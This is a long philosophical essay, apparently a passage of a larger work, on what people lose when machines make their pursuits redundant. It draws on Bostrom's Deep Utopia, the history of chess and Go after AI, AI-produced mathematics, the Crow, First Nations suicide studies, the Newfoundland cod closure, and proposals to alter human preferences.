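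The definition fits some pursuits better than others. Cooking dinner has an aim that a machine could achieve, so a cook who insists on making her own pastry would be playing a game by Suits's standard, even if she didn't think of it that way. The flute player wants to play this tune on this flute, and there is no easier way to do that. Redundancy would therefore change cooking more than amateur music. Suits's Grasshopper, however, thinks art would die out in utopia, because its subject is human hopes and failures and there would be none left to portray. That argument seems stronger for tragic novels than for dance tunes.

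A character in his book, Skepticus, objects to its conclusion, saying that most people would find life not worth living unless they believed they were doing something useful. The Grasshopper partly agrees, and expects some utopians to persuade themselves that their carpentry and science are not games. A person may enjoy golf on Saturday when her week contains other things, but that doesn't show she would be content to play golf all week.

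### Shallow and deep redundancy

Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) examines that problem in a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose needs human effort. In an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *The path to utopia* (2024), he compared the things people have to do, such as earning the rent or brushing their teeth, to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts together. He asks what would give a life its shape if people no longer had to do those things.

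The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, explains the distinction the book relies on between shallow and deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines have taken over people's jobs. Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure could cope with that if it taught people to enjoy conversation, sport, nature and the arts. In deep redundancy, technology also removes the need for what people do for their own benefit in their free time. Someone who runs to stay fit could have tiny robots condition her body while she sleeps, and someone who studies French could have it written into her brain.

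Both examples separate a motive from an activity. Many runners say they run for their health, and they might stop if they could be just as healthy without running. According to Arena Magazine, Bostrom examines shopping, exercise, learning and parenting in this way and finds that much of their apparent intrinsic value is instrumental. This conclusion is hardest to accept for parenting. If an artificial nanny were better for the child in every respect, including having the right flaws, a parent who insisted on doing the job herself would seem to be putting her own satisfaction first.

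Bostrom doesn't think this settles the matter. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he called relationships one of the more plausible places to find a purpose that survives. He said that even if a robot could replace a parent without anyone noticing, a different being would be in the parent's role, and people who care about truth in relationships could count that as a loss. The argument works for a child who already has a parent, but it applies less clearly to children who have never known anyone but the nanny.

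*Deep Utopia* offers five defences (The Independent calls them "rings") against the emptiness people might feel when their efforts are no longer needed. The table applies each defence to the flute.

| Defence | What it means | What it does for the flute |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | People feel far better than anyone does now | Nothing, if a drug or a change to the brain gives more pleasure |
| Texture of experience | The pleasure comes with rich content, such as beauty or understanding | Little, since better music would supply the content |
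| Activity for its own sake | People do things that are worth doing, and don't merely have experiences | Protects it as one worthwhile activity among many |
| Artificial purpose | People set themselves goals and limit the means | Protects it for anyone who chooses a goal that involves it |
| Social and cultural entanglement | Other people, or a tradition, want something that only a particular person can give | Protects it wherever somebody wants her to play |

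People could have pleasure and texture of experience without playing the flute. Bostrom still takes both seriously, and told Clearer Thinking that raw pleasure might turn out to be the most important item on the list. A hedonist could ignore the other items. Valuing activity for its own sake rules out a life of passive bliss, but it doesn't favour the flute over dancing.

An artificial purpose, like the goal in golf, includes a limit on how it may be achieved, so getting a machine's help would defeat it. A player could resolve to learn a difficult flute sonata by practising, without having the skill written into her brain. But the same kind of limit would give just as much point to any other goal she might have picked, and a person who can choose her goals freely might wonder why she should bother with a hard one.

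Entanglement is a stronger defence, because the reason comes from outside her. *The Independent*'s example is a handmade gift meant to express a feeling for another person. If a grandmother has asked to have her granddaughter play at her funeral, a machine that plays more beautifully can't carry out the request. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepts cases like this one but finds others gimmicky. For example, somebody could arrange to be miserable unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the friend has a real reason to climb it. The funeral is more convincing because the grandmother asks because she wants to hear the flute, or wants her family to, and not in order to give anyone a purpose. But this defence fails if everyone who might have asked has come to prefer something else.

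Some people would still want to make the world better, but none of this lets them do so on any scale. Hammerton notes that a leading theory of meaning, by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, requires a meaningful life to produce something of value, so lives in deep utopia would fall short. Bostrom replies that it may be enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains in the book how to weigh a shortage of meaning against an abundance of beautiful experience, so nobody can tell whether the experience would make up for the shortage.

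### A difficulty with an off switch

Yudkowsky would keep more of the struggle and wants a good future to offer high challenge. He starts from the familiar forecast that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. But games take effort too, so engineers could build programs to help with the hard parts, then programs to play the rest, until the player is just staring at a screen showing that she has won. He would rather remove poor work to make room for better work. He also thinks a race matters only if the runner could lose it and is relying on her own ability.

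He makes an exception for goals where the result matters more than anyone's enjoyment of the search. A researcher who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer should gladly buy one from a passing alien for thirty dollars. So his preference for challenge is no reason to prolong an illness or a famine so that other people can be useful.

A hard flute passage remains just as hard for a flutist when a machine can play it. The obvious objection is that a difficulty one can switch off isn't the same difficulty, and Yudkowsky partly concedes this in his law about roads that bypass a challenge. But the only change for the flutist is that nothing forces her to continue, which was already true of every amateur.

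The objection has more force when danger is part of what defines the activity. A climber who can summon instant rescue isn't risking her life, however steep the rock. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander highlights Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where utopia's technology doesn't operate and a fall can kill. Alexander points out that if a climber dying in a crevasse shouts that she regrets her choice, either someone saves her, in which case the danger wasn't quite real, or the society lets people die for the sake of authenticity.

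Alexander also doubts that sport would survive complete knowledge. If a computer could predict from a lifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift next year, a weightlifting contest would mostly test who had missed the fewest sessions. If everybody had an artificial body, the owner of the best one would win. These are problems for elite competition, and would matter less to someone who lifts weights in a garage with two friends.

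### Chess and Go after the machines won

People still play chess in large numbers, although on Orwell's principle they should have given it up once machines could beat them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free program on a phone can now beat anyone alive. Chess.com, the largest site for playing online, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022, reported 10 million active members on a single day the next month, and passed 200 million members in 2025.

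The membership figures show that a game can grow enormously even when everyone playing it knows that a machine plays it better, but they don't show that machines made chess more attractive. Registered members aren't all regular players, and the pandemic and a popular television drama about a chess prodigy contributed to the growth.

The growth depended on keeping machines out of the games. Chess.com said in 2020 that it was closing more than 500 accounts a day for cheating. In correspondence chess, by contrast, where players have days to consider each move, the international federation lets them consult engines. Nearly all serious players do, and almost every game at the top level is now a draw. Orwell's principle holds rather well here, since competitors feel obliged to use the machine where the rules allow it. A player who wants a human contest needs a rule that binds her opponent too,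 because her own willpower isn't enough.

The best-known player to stop is Lee Sedol, who was one of the strongest players in the world at Go, the East Asian board game. The program AlphaGo beat him four games to one in 2016. He retired in 2019 and said that even if he became number one, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had also been in dispute with the Korean Go association, but there is no reason to doubt what he said about himself.

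Other Go professionals kept playing. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021 and found that players made better decisions and tried new moves more often after programs surpassed humans. Go has been less successful than chess at attracting players, at least in Japan, where surveys recorded a long decline that began well before AlphaGo.

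Lee's case suggests that how much people are harmed when a machine surpasses them depends on what they were playing for. Being the best Go player in the world had meant knowing as much about the game as anyone did. He lost that when the machine surpassed him, even though his human rivals were no stronger than before. An amateur who loses to a neighbour most weeks doesn't suffer this loss, because they were never the best.

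### What people think effort is worth

Experiments give some idea of whether people value effort when they don't need its results. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely asked some people to assemble a plain storage box and others to inspect one already assembled. The builders offered an average of 78 cents for their box, and the others offered 48 cents. People who had folded paper frogs and cranes offered 23 cents for their own, almost as much as the 27 cents other people offered for an expert's. Other people offered 5 cents for the amateurs' work.

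Building a box from a kit takes about as little skill as assembling Orwell's ready-made table with a few pegs and a piece of sandpaper. He thought such work too easy to be creative, yet people became fond of what they made. Their fondness also depended on finishing. In another experiment, builders who completed a box offered $1.46 for it, while those the researchers stopped before the last steps offered 59 cents.

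The builders may simply have overrated their work. The paper cranes support this explanation, since the people who folded them also expected strangers to share their high opinion. But the bids may reflect more than a judgement of quality, because someone can know that her crane is lopsided and still want to keep it because she made it.

Outsiders sometimes value handwork too. Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer found in *The Handmade Effect* (2015) that people considered a product more attractive when they believed it was handmade, largely because it seemed to contain love. Shoppers favoured handmade gifts for people they loved but not for more distant acquaintances, and they would pay more for handmade goods when buying to express love than when buying for the best performance. This closely fits Bostrom's defence from entanglement. It is less encouraging for a craftsman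 who sells to strangers, because customers who just want a good chair will have no particular reason to buy his.

### Play among the hungry

Pursuits might lose their place through hardship as well as abundance. The economist Robin Hanson has described an economy of "ems", computer emulations of human brains, in which competition drives wages down to bare subsistence. Many readers feared that such a world would have no room for laughter, music or hobbies. In Overcoming Bias' *Play Will Persist*, Hanson answers that foragers and farmers also lived near subsistence and played a great deal, as do many animals, including birds, turtles and fish.

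Hanson quotes an estimate that young animals use 2 to 15% of their daily calories on play. Play can also be dangerous. In one study, sea lions attacked 102 seal pups and killed 26, and 22 of the dead had been playing just beforehand. That would be stronger evidence of the danger if we also knew how many pups were playing and survived. Still, Hanson reasons that a habit that takes so much energy and carries such risk must bring large benefits, such as practice, exploration and trust, and that ems (emulated human brains) would need these too.

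This is good evidence that play can survive hard competition, but weaker evidence about a world where human skills are redundant. If animals play because practice helps them later, that benefit disappears once nobody needs the skill. The taste for play could easily outlast its usefulness, as the taste for sugar has, but only for as long as people didn't alter it. Hanson offers little assurance about the indefinite future. His argument also concerns play in general, which could continue even if people gave up a particular pursuit, such as playing the flute.

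### Mathematics

Mathematicians are facing this question now. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts by an AI system, covering nearly 400 families of problems. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, also report that on November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, produced with the AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was about seventeen million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to the paper, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. Mathematicians then had grounds for accepting the theorem, but someone still had to explain why the argument works.

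Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that mathematicians prove theorems to check discoveries, but that their real goal is understanding. His example is the general equation of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve it. Évariste Galois then explained why, using the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Galois's ideas transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof. Klainerman therefore thinks that a machine that finds proofs leaves people the most important part of mathematics and frees them to look for ideas like Galois's.

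This answer depends on machines being poor at finding such ideas. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July of that year that AI would surpass people within a few years at proposing conjectures and definitions as well as at proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, partly because it demoralises young mathematicians. That is a reason to be careful about announcing it, but it isn't evidence that Tsimerman is wrong. A defence that rests on what machines can't yet do also fails once they can do it, a problem that Orwell's opponents kept running into.

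Hadari and Koberda therefore assume the worst case, in which people can never again follow the newest results in mathematics, even with a patient machine to explain them. They distinguish knowledge, meaning established results, from three things mathematicians do: understanding results, fitting them into a wider picture, and finding the concepts that turn a confused problem into a clear question. Machines could supply the knowledge, but a person who works until she understands Galois theory has exercised her own mind, even though others understood it long before.

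From this they argue for what they call intergenerational stewardship. They say that thinking well is part of human flourishing, and that people who want to take part in intellectual life should have the opportunity. Training a mathematician takes a long apprenticeship, so a generation that let the training lapse would also be deciding for its successors. They add that machines now perform the tasks beginners used to learn on, and that nobody should count on machines to restore the tradition later.

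This argument gives a stronger reason to keep mathematics open to people than for any particular person to do it. Hadari and Koberda deliberately leave aside what motivates individual mathematicians. Their premises would also support philosophy, or any other pursuit that exercises thought and judgement to the same degree, so someone who thinks mathematics has a value of its own will want a further argument.

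Kai Yao, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, offers a more practical reason to keep learning. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) separates three claims that people often confuse: that a task is obsolete, that a skill is obsolete, and that the practice which formed the skill is obsolete. Hardly anyone calculates with logarithm tables now, and little is lost. But a student who writes proofs is also learning what counts as a reason and when to distrust a result. Yao thinks a society needs people with this judgement if it is to question the work it hands to machines. Yao assumes that machines carry out tasks perfectly but have no authority to decide which tasks are worth doing. Learning is still useful on those terms, so Yao's defence depends on learning not being completely redundant.

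Mathematics also has a problem that chess doesn't, because a theorem needs proving only once. Two people who play chess tonight will probably produce a game that nobody has played before, whatever machines can do. But many mathematicians hoped to be the first to know something. William Seeker could refuse to look at the answer and work it out for himself, but he would know that it had already been found. In his interview with Bi, Bostrom suggested that ignorance might become scarce, and that people with very long lives might save a few mysteries for later, like good bottles of champagne. They would still have the pleasure of finding out, but they wouldn't be the first to discover the answer.

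Much of the mathematical community responded to the October manuscripts by trying to understand them. According to Hadari and Koberda, mathematicians organised seminars on individual results, wrote their own explanations and looked for generalisations, but many still felt something was missing.

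## What have people lost when their pursuits disappeared?

Mathematicians can keep proving theorems no matter how good machines become at it. The Crow, a people of the northern Plains, lost a pursuit more completely, because in the 1880s one of the central acts of their lives became impossible. Other groups have lost languages, fisheries and crafts, and some people have been relieved to give up old ways of living. These cases are the closest thing to evidence about what people would lose if the pursuits they value now disappeared, though many also involve poverty or conquest.

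### Counting coup

A Crow warrior counted coup by doing something dangerous to an armed enemy, such as touching him with a stick or taking his weapon. He could also plant a coup-stick in the ground during a battle and refuse to retreat past it. The philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear, in *Radical Hope* (2006), interprets these acts as ways of making rival tribes recognise a Crow boundary. The United States government eventually confined the Crow to a reservation and stopped them fighting their neighbours, and hunters nearly wiped out the buffalo. Plenty Coups, the last great Crow chief, said of that time that "after this nothing happened".

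Lear takes the remark seriously. The philosopher Charles Taylor, reviewing Lear's book in The New York Review of Books in 2007, explains that a warrior had always risked failing to defend his stick, but on the reservation he couldn't even try, because nothing he did there would have counted as defending it.

Losing hunting and war was worse for the Crow than losing something they enjoyed. A flutist whose flute burns still knows what playing well would be, but the Crow had used hunting and war to judge whether a man was brave and whether a life was going well. Even cooking a meal had meant feeding people who would hunt and fight, and though the Crow could still cook, their meals no longer had that purpose. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, said she was trying to live a life she did not understand. In a later essay, discussed in a review of *Wisdom Won from Illness*, Lear describes people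 in this position as unable to see how to carry the concepts of their past into their future. If he is right, horse races and dances could have replaced the excitement of war but not the way the Crow had judged courage and a good life.

Plenty Coups nevertheless led his people towards farming and schooling. Lear calls this attitude radical hope, which he defines as hope for a good that people don't yet have the concepts to understand (quoted in The Marginalian's *Radical Hope*, 2016).

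Philosophers responding to Lear have asked how complete the loss was. In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, Hubert Dreyfus finds Lear uncertain about this and contrasts the total loss of meaning Lear describes with cases in which devastated peoples rebuilt working societies. In *The Fate of a Warrior Culture*, Nancy Sherman asks what it means for a culture to suffer "annihilation" and for its people to go on afterward.

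The life of Joe Medicine Crow gives the critics some support. As an American soldier in the Second World War, he touched a German soldier in combat, took his weapon, led a war party and drove off horses belonging to the SS. These deeds traditionally made someone a Crow war chief, and his elders recognised them when he came home, which they couldn't have done if the concept had died in the 1880s. Lear could reply that touching a German didn't mark a Crow boundary, so the deeds survived without their old purpose. That seems fair, but it means the loss wasn't total.

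We also can't tell from the testimony how much the end of counting coup mattered by itself, because the same people lost most of their land, their main food and many relatives within a few decades.

### Youth suicide in British Columbia

The psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde tried to measure the effects of cultural loss. They thought that young people protect their own lives partly because they see the person they will become as themselves, and that a broken culture makes this harder. In *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), they used coroners' records from 1987 to 1992 to count suicides among people aged 15 to 24 for each of 196 First Nations bands, the officially recognised communities. They also recorded whether each band had any of six markers of "cultural continuity".

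| Marker | Youth suicides per 100,000 a year in bands with it | In bands without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Early land claims | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Most pupils in band-run schools | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Some control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |
| A building for cultural use | 99.4 | 128.7 |

Bands with none of the markers had a youth suicide rate of 137.5, and bands with all six had no youth suicides. In *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, Chandler and Lalonde report a similar pattern for 1993 to 2000, using two more markers. They found almost no relation between suicide and a rough index of poverty.

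The numbers behind these rates are small. About 2,200 young people lived in self-governing bands, so a rate of 18.2 means two deaths. At the other bands' rate, about 13 would have died. That gap is probably too wide to be luck, but two or three more deaths would have at least doubled the rate in self-governing bands.

Luck does explain another famous result, that 111 of the 196 bands had no youth suicides. There were 97 deaths in all, about half a death per band, so if every band had been the same size and faced the same risk, around 60% would have had none. The actual share was 57%. Chandler and Lalonde also say that over 90% of the suicides were in under 10% of the bands, but this can't be right if 85 bands had at least one of the 97 deaths. Their better evidence that the bands really differed is that communities with low or high rates in one period generally had similar rates in the other.

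The markers are also a poor measure of pursuits. A band that runs its own fire service has gained power, but its members may not carve or sing. The marker closest to pursuits, having a cultural building, was associated with one of the smallest differences, and the researchers didn't record how much people used the building. *Inuktut Vitality as a Protective Factor of Suicide Risk among Nunavut Inuit* (Loggie, 2025) repeats an earlier suggestion that "local control" would be a better name for what the markers have in common. *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* (Oster, Grier and colleagues, 2014) makes a similar criticism.

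Chandler and Lalonde accept that a third factor may cause both the community action and the low suicide rates. A community with trusted leaders and few family breakdowns might find it easier to win self-government and also lose fewer of its children to suicide.

### Does language make a difference?

A language is closer to a pursuit than a fire service is, since people practise it together and learn it from their elders. *Aboriginal Language Knowledge and Youth Suicide* (Hallett, Chandler and Lalonde, 2007) uses the same 1987–1992 deaths to compare bands by how many members could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language. According to Loggie, the 16 bands where more than half could do so had one youth suicide, a rate of 13.0 per 100,000, and the other 136 bands had 84, a rate of 96.6. At the higher rate, the 16 bands would have had about seven.

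This is a large difference, but again it rests on very few deaths, and bands that kept their language may have suffered less interference in other ways. Loggie's own study, of Inuit communities in Nunavut, measured change within each community, which removes some of the permanent differences between them. Suicide rates tended to fall where more people came to use Inuktut as their main language at home. The relationship was modest, but it remained after adjustment for income, education and employment.

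Australian results are mixed. *Suicide rates for young Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people* (Gibson, Stuart and colleagues, 2021) examined 127 suicides among people aged 10 to 19 in Queensland. The rate was 26 per 100,000 in areas with low "cultural social capital" and 14 in other areas. The index used to measure this covers contact with family and friends as well as ceremonies and cultural events, so it can't separate their effects. The study found no significant difference by language use, but it counted an area as high in language use if as few as 5% of residents spoke an Indigenous language at home, far below the Canadian threshold. Later that year, *Indigenous languages and cultural connection* (Griffith University, 2021) reported that more language use was associated with lower suicide rates in remote areas and in areas with the most discrimination.

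The young people in the first Canadian study were born between 1963 and 1977. Canada had banned the potlatch, a ceremonial feast at which hosts give away wealth, from 1885 to 1951, and staff at residential schools had punished children for speaking their own languages. So most of these young people had never had the way of life their great-grandparents lost. If the association is causal, the harm reached people with no personal attachment to the old pursuits. But they also inherited the poverty, family separation and discrimination that came with the suppression, so the studies can't show that losing a pursuit would do similar harm in a free and prosperous society.

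### Newfoundland after the cod

On 2 July 1992 the Canadian government closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador, after overfishing had nearly destroyed the stock. About 30,000 people lost their work. The government promised a two-year pause, but apart from limited catches, the closure lasted until 2024.

Newfoundland comes closer to a case of losing a pursuit alone, because nobody had conquered it or banned its customs, but the loss still came with unemployment. The province's population fell from about 568,000 in 1991 to 513,000 in 2001, according to census figures. In *Outport Adaptations* (2001), Lawrence Hamilton and Melissa Butler used official statistics from the crisis to describe fishing communities losing their young adults while the industry turned to crab and shrimp. By the end of the 1990s, the province's catch was worth more than before the closure, but it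 supported fewer people.

Even so, national surveys in the 2000s found people in the province about as satisfied with their lives as other Canadians, or slightly more so. This might mean that they recovered, but it is weak evidence about the fishers. They were only around one in twenty of the population to begin with, and the surveys counted those who had left as residents of somewhere else.

These figures don't measure what it was like to stop fishing, but the "food fishery" gives a better clue. This is a short season in which residents may catch a few cod a day to eat at home. Governments have allowed one in most years since the late 1990s. People who earn their living in other ways still take boats out for it, so catching cod evidently gave them something besides a wage.

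### Work that people were glad to drop

Hardly anyone washes clothes by hand for its own sake. *Engines of Liberation* (2005), by the economists Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu, cites a 1940s study in which an American farm woman took about four hours to wash 38 pounds of laundry by hand and 41 minutes with a machine. Families bought the machines as soon as they could afford them and have shown no wish to go back.

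The hours saved did not all turn into leisure. Joann Vanek reported in *Time Spent in Housework* (1974) that American housewives without jobs spent about as long on housework in the 1960s as in the 1920s, and more time on laundry, because families owned more clothes and washed them more often. American women's housework later fell from 30 hours a week in 1965 to 17.5 in 1995, according to *Is Anyone Doing the Housework?* (2000) by Suzanne Bianchi and colleagues. Paid jobs, smaller families and lower standards also contributed to that fall, so time-use data alone can't prove that people disliked the work.

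Ratings of enjoyment are more direct. In a 1985 American survey that John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey describe in *Time for Life* (1997), people rated laundry among their least enjoyable activities and fishing among the most enjoyable. Some women may have missed talking at the public wash-house, but they could still meet without doing laundry, and nobody had to persuade them to stop washing clothes there.

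Subsistence farming is a less clear case. Agriculture employed over 40% of the world's workers in 1991 and about a quarter by the early 2020s. *Who Wants to Farm?* (Leavy and Hossain, 2014) drew on interviews in ten developing countries and found that few young people hoped to farm and few parents wanted it for them. Their reasons included hard work, low status, poor returns and the difficulty of getting land. Some might have stayed if they'd had a decent farm of their own, so their leaving doesn't prove they disliked growing food. In Britain, where people don't have to grow their own food, Greenpeace counted more than 170,000 people on waiting lists for allotments in 2023.

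People seem to have been happy to lose the compulsion, the exhaustion and the risk of hunger. When an activity also had attractions, a smaller, voluntary version often survived. This is a stronger argument for keeping the pursuits that people already choose for pleasure, such as playing the flute, than for keeping every old way of doing things.

### When can a pursuit come back?

A loss matters less if later generations can reverse it. The charity Heritage Crafts keeps a Red List of traditional crafts in the United Kingdom. It classes a craft as endangered if enough makers remain to pass it on but its future is in serious doubt, and as critically endangered if it is at serious risk of no longer being practised. Earlier editions classed concert flute making as critically endangered. Crafts that nobody practises any more are listed as extinct, and the rest as currently viable. The latest edition,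 from 2025, covered 285 crafts and classed 93 as endangered and 72 as critically endangered, up from 84 and 62 in 2023. The list also grew over that period, so the increase doesn't reflect decline alone.

People can sometimes revive a craft that this list classes as extinct. The first edition, in 2017, listed sieve and riddle making as extinct because the last maker had retired. Steve Overthrow, a craftsman in Somerset, heard about this and took up the craft, with surviving old sieves available to examine. By 2019 the charity had moved it to critically endangered. Mouth-blown sheet glass went onto the extinct list in 2023, but workshops in Germany and France still make it, and someone from Britain could go there to learn.

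Pacific wayfinding, the art of crossing open ocean without instruments, left fewer objects for a museum to keep. A navigator steers by the rising and setting points of stars, the behaviour of birds, and the feel of ocean swells under the hull. Hawaiians had lost the skill centuries before the Polynesian Voyaging Society built a double-hulled canoe, *Hōkūleʻa*, and planned to sail it to Tahiti in 1976. The society turned to Mau Piailug, from the Micronesian island of Satawal, one of a handful of people who still had the full traditional training. He guided the canoe across some 2,500 miles of ocean, and about 17,000 people met it at Papeete.

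Piailug then taught Nainoa Thompson, who in 1980 became the first Hawaiian in centuries to navigate that route without instruments. Piailug worried that young people on Satawal were losing interest in navigation, and he broke with custom by teaching outsiders. In 2007 he initiated Thompson and more than a dozen others as master navigators, in Satawal's first such ceremony for about half a century.

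The navigation Hawaiians learned differed somewhat from what their ancestors had lost. Piailug's methods were Micronesian, and Thompson had worked out part of his own system by studying the stars in a Honolulu planetarium. But if Piailug and the few others like him had died before 1976, Hawaiians would have had to rely on written accounts and experiment. They might have learned the stars that way, but a book probably couldn't have taught them the feel of the swells.

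A skill becomes much harder to recover when its last good teacher dies, and hardest when it leaves few objects or records to work from. A pursuit can also lose its materials, as cod fishing nearly did, or its purpose, as counting coup did. The Crow kept the coup stick, the stories and the knowledge of how to do it, but they could not bring back the world of rival hunting peoples that the practice depended on, and few of them would want the wars back.

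### Costs that pass and costs that last

When a pursuit ends, people who were attached to it may grieve, lose income and have to start again in middle age. These harms last only until those people adapt or die. On Quigley's account, the harm of losing an attachment ends the same way. A lasting harm falls on people born later, who have less worth doing or understand less about how to live.

In 1973 a volcano destroyed about a third of the houses on Heimaey, an Icelandic island with a prosperous fishing town. Families who lost their homes were more likely to move away for good. In *The Gift of Moving* (2022), the economists Emi Nakamura, Jósef Sigurdsson and Jón Steinsson found that people under 25 who moved because of the destruction got much more schooling and earned much more over their lives than they would have if they had stayed. Their parents did slightly worse. Schooling and earnings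 leave out much of what makes a life good, and the young people could still take up fishing in other Icelandic towns. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a lasting loss from the distress of the generation that has to change.

The Crow testimony and the first years of the cod closure are also mainly evidence about people who had lived with what they lost and had no choice about losing it. Force adds to the harm. When a government bans a man's ceremony, he loses some control over his life and learns that the government doesn't respect him. A woman who gives up the flute for something she prefers keeps that control, even if she later regrets her choice. The Canadian suicide studies include people born after the original loss, but only in cases where that loss was forced and much of the mistreatment continued.

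For the flute, the most relevant group would be people born into comfort and freedom after their grandparents willingly gave up a pursuit. None of these studies compares them with similar people whose grandparents kept it. The records of laundry and farming show only that such people rarely ask for the old work back.

Even the contentment of people who grew up without a pursuit would be hard to interpret. A Hawaiian teenager in 1970 probably wouldn't have said that ocean navigation was missing from his life, because he had never seen anyone do it. But when the voyaging canoe *Hōkūleʻa* sailed in 1976, many Hawaiians his age wanted to learn it.

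## Would it be acceptable to change the preferences instead?

The Hawaiian teenager who never missed ocean navigation was content by accident, but a future society could bring about the same contentment on purpose. Suppose a woman has played the wooden flute for forty years, and the last flute makers are about to close their workshops. Doctors offer her a painless procedure that would replace her wish to play the flute with a love of a newer instrument. She would remember her years of playing but would no longer want them back.

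Defenders of the procedure argue that going without something deprives a person only if she wants it. After the procedure the woman would want something she could have, so she would have nothing to grieve over. If the new instrument suited her better, she would also be happier. Any reason for keeping the flute that depends on her attachment to it would disappear along with the attachment. Defenders can add that parents, friends and advertisers already change people's tastes without asking, and that nobody thinks a man is wronged when his friends get him to like jazz. On their view, the procedure differs from these influences only in being faster and more reliable.

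The argument for changing preferences is most appealing when nobody can give people what they want. A Newfoundland fisherman who lost his work when the cod fishery closed in 1992 might have missed his old life for decades, and it would be hard to blame him for taking a pill that ended the longing. The argument is less appealing in the case of the flute, because anyone with a knife and a piece of wood could satisfy her wish.

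### More pleasure from the same things

The philosopher David Pearce (1995), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering. He starts from the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency of people's moods to drift back towards a baseline that depends heavily on their genes. The joy of winning the lottery or getting married fades, for example. He would raise that baseline, first with drugs and later by changing genes.

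People feel happy "about" particular things, such as a lover or a promotion, and Pearce thinks evolution made those connections because they helped our ancestors' genes spread. Once engineers understand the connections, they could change them. People could then use their second-order desires (desires about what to desire) to decide what to enjoy, so someone who wishes she loved exercise could come to love it.

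He promises that nothing people enjoyed before the change will become unavailable or less satisfying. A musician could ask for richer connections between his pleasure system and the parts of his brain involved in appreciating music. Couples could have their brains adjusted so that each partner always found the other uniquely fulfilling. A flute player could presumably have a similar adjustment made for playing the flute.

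Pearce gave a rough illustration in an interview with Raal (2025) in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*. If feelings now range from −10 to +10, engineers might move the range to between +70 and +100. People would still have a reason to prefer one thing to another, because +100 feels much better than +70. Raal says Pearce's favoured method, changing the genome, would raise happiness and leave people's preferences in place.

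The case for removing the woman's wish to play the flute is weaker if engineers can make her happier without changing which instrument she prefers. Suppose she gets +4 from the flute and +3 from the newer instrument. If engineers add 80 to everything, she gets 84 and 83, and she goes on playing the flute. To justify changing her preference, somebody would need a reason other than her happiness, such as the cost of keeping flute makers in business or her own wish to have different tastes.

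The promise that nothing will be lost may also be less secure than it sounds. Pearce says the new music would make the celestial music heard by medieval mystics seem like "a child's toy tin-whistle". If so, playing the flute could feel as good as it ever did and nearly all flute players could still give it up, because people choose between pursuits by comparing them. He also expects that later generations may outlaw deliberately re-creating today's ordinary range of moods. Flute lessons could continue under such a law, but a beginner could no longer feel wretched about her bad notes. Pearce would reply that she could recognize them just as clearly from a drop in mood from +100 to +70.

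### Growing out of a pursuit

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defends larger changes. Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. The central capacities are to stay healthy, to think, and to enjoy life and respond to it with suitable emotions.

His argument appeals to values people already have. They spend heavily on health and education, and people with the sharpest minds seem especially likely to want sharper ones. He adds that posthumans could live in many more ways than humans can, and that it would be surprising if the human ways included all the best ones. He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley and has no good reason to think the valley contains everything worth having.

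Even if a posthuman life is better, becoming posthuman might not be good for a particular person. Joe Bloggs can admit that Joseph Haydn had the better life, but if Bloggs turned into Haydn there might be no Bloggs left to benefit. Bostrom thinks people could avoid this problem, and he lists the conditions under which the case is strongest:

- The change is gradual, and the person freely and competently chooses each step.
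- It adds to her capacities without removing old ones, and she can still use the old ones from time to time.
- She keeps her memories, many of her basic desires, and many of her relationships.
- The change fits the story she tells about her own life.

He sees no reason to set a stricter standard for technology than for emigration or religious conversion, and points out that nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up.

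The doctors' procedure would fail some of these conditions, since it works all at once and removes a central desire. But a slower change could meet them all and still end her playing. To illustrate early enhancement, Bostrom imagines someone who used to spend weekends in the pub with old friends, talking about football. As her mind improves, she finds new friends who discuss things that now seem more important to her. He says her life improves by any reasonable criteria, but her old friends might disagree. He also thinks a person who has learned to love Schoenberg can still delight in a folk song, so the flute player might still enjoy playing occasionally.

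He also distinguishes interests that depend on what people are currently like from interests that give them a reason to stay that way. People have a reason to sleep, but that gives them no reason to keep needing sleep. Mr Bloggs's devotion to Mrs Bloggs, however, could give him a reason to stay human. If what she wants most is for him not to become posthuman, the change could be bad for him even though it would make him healthier and wiser.

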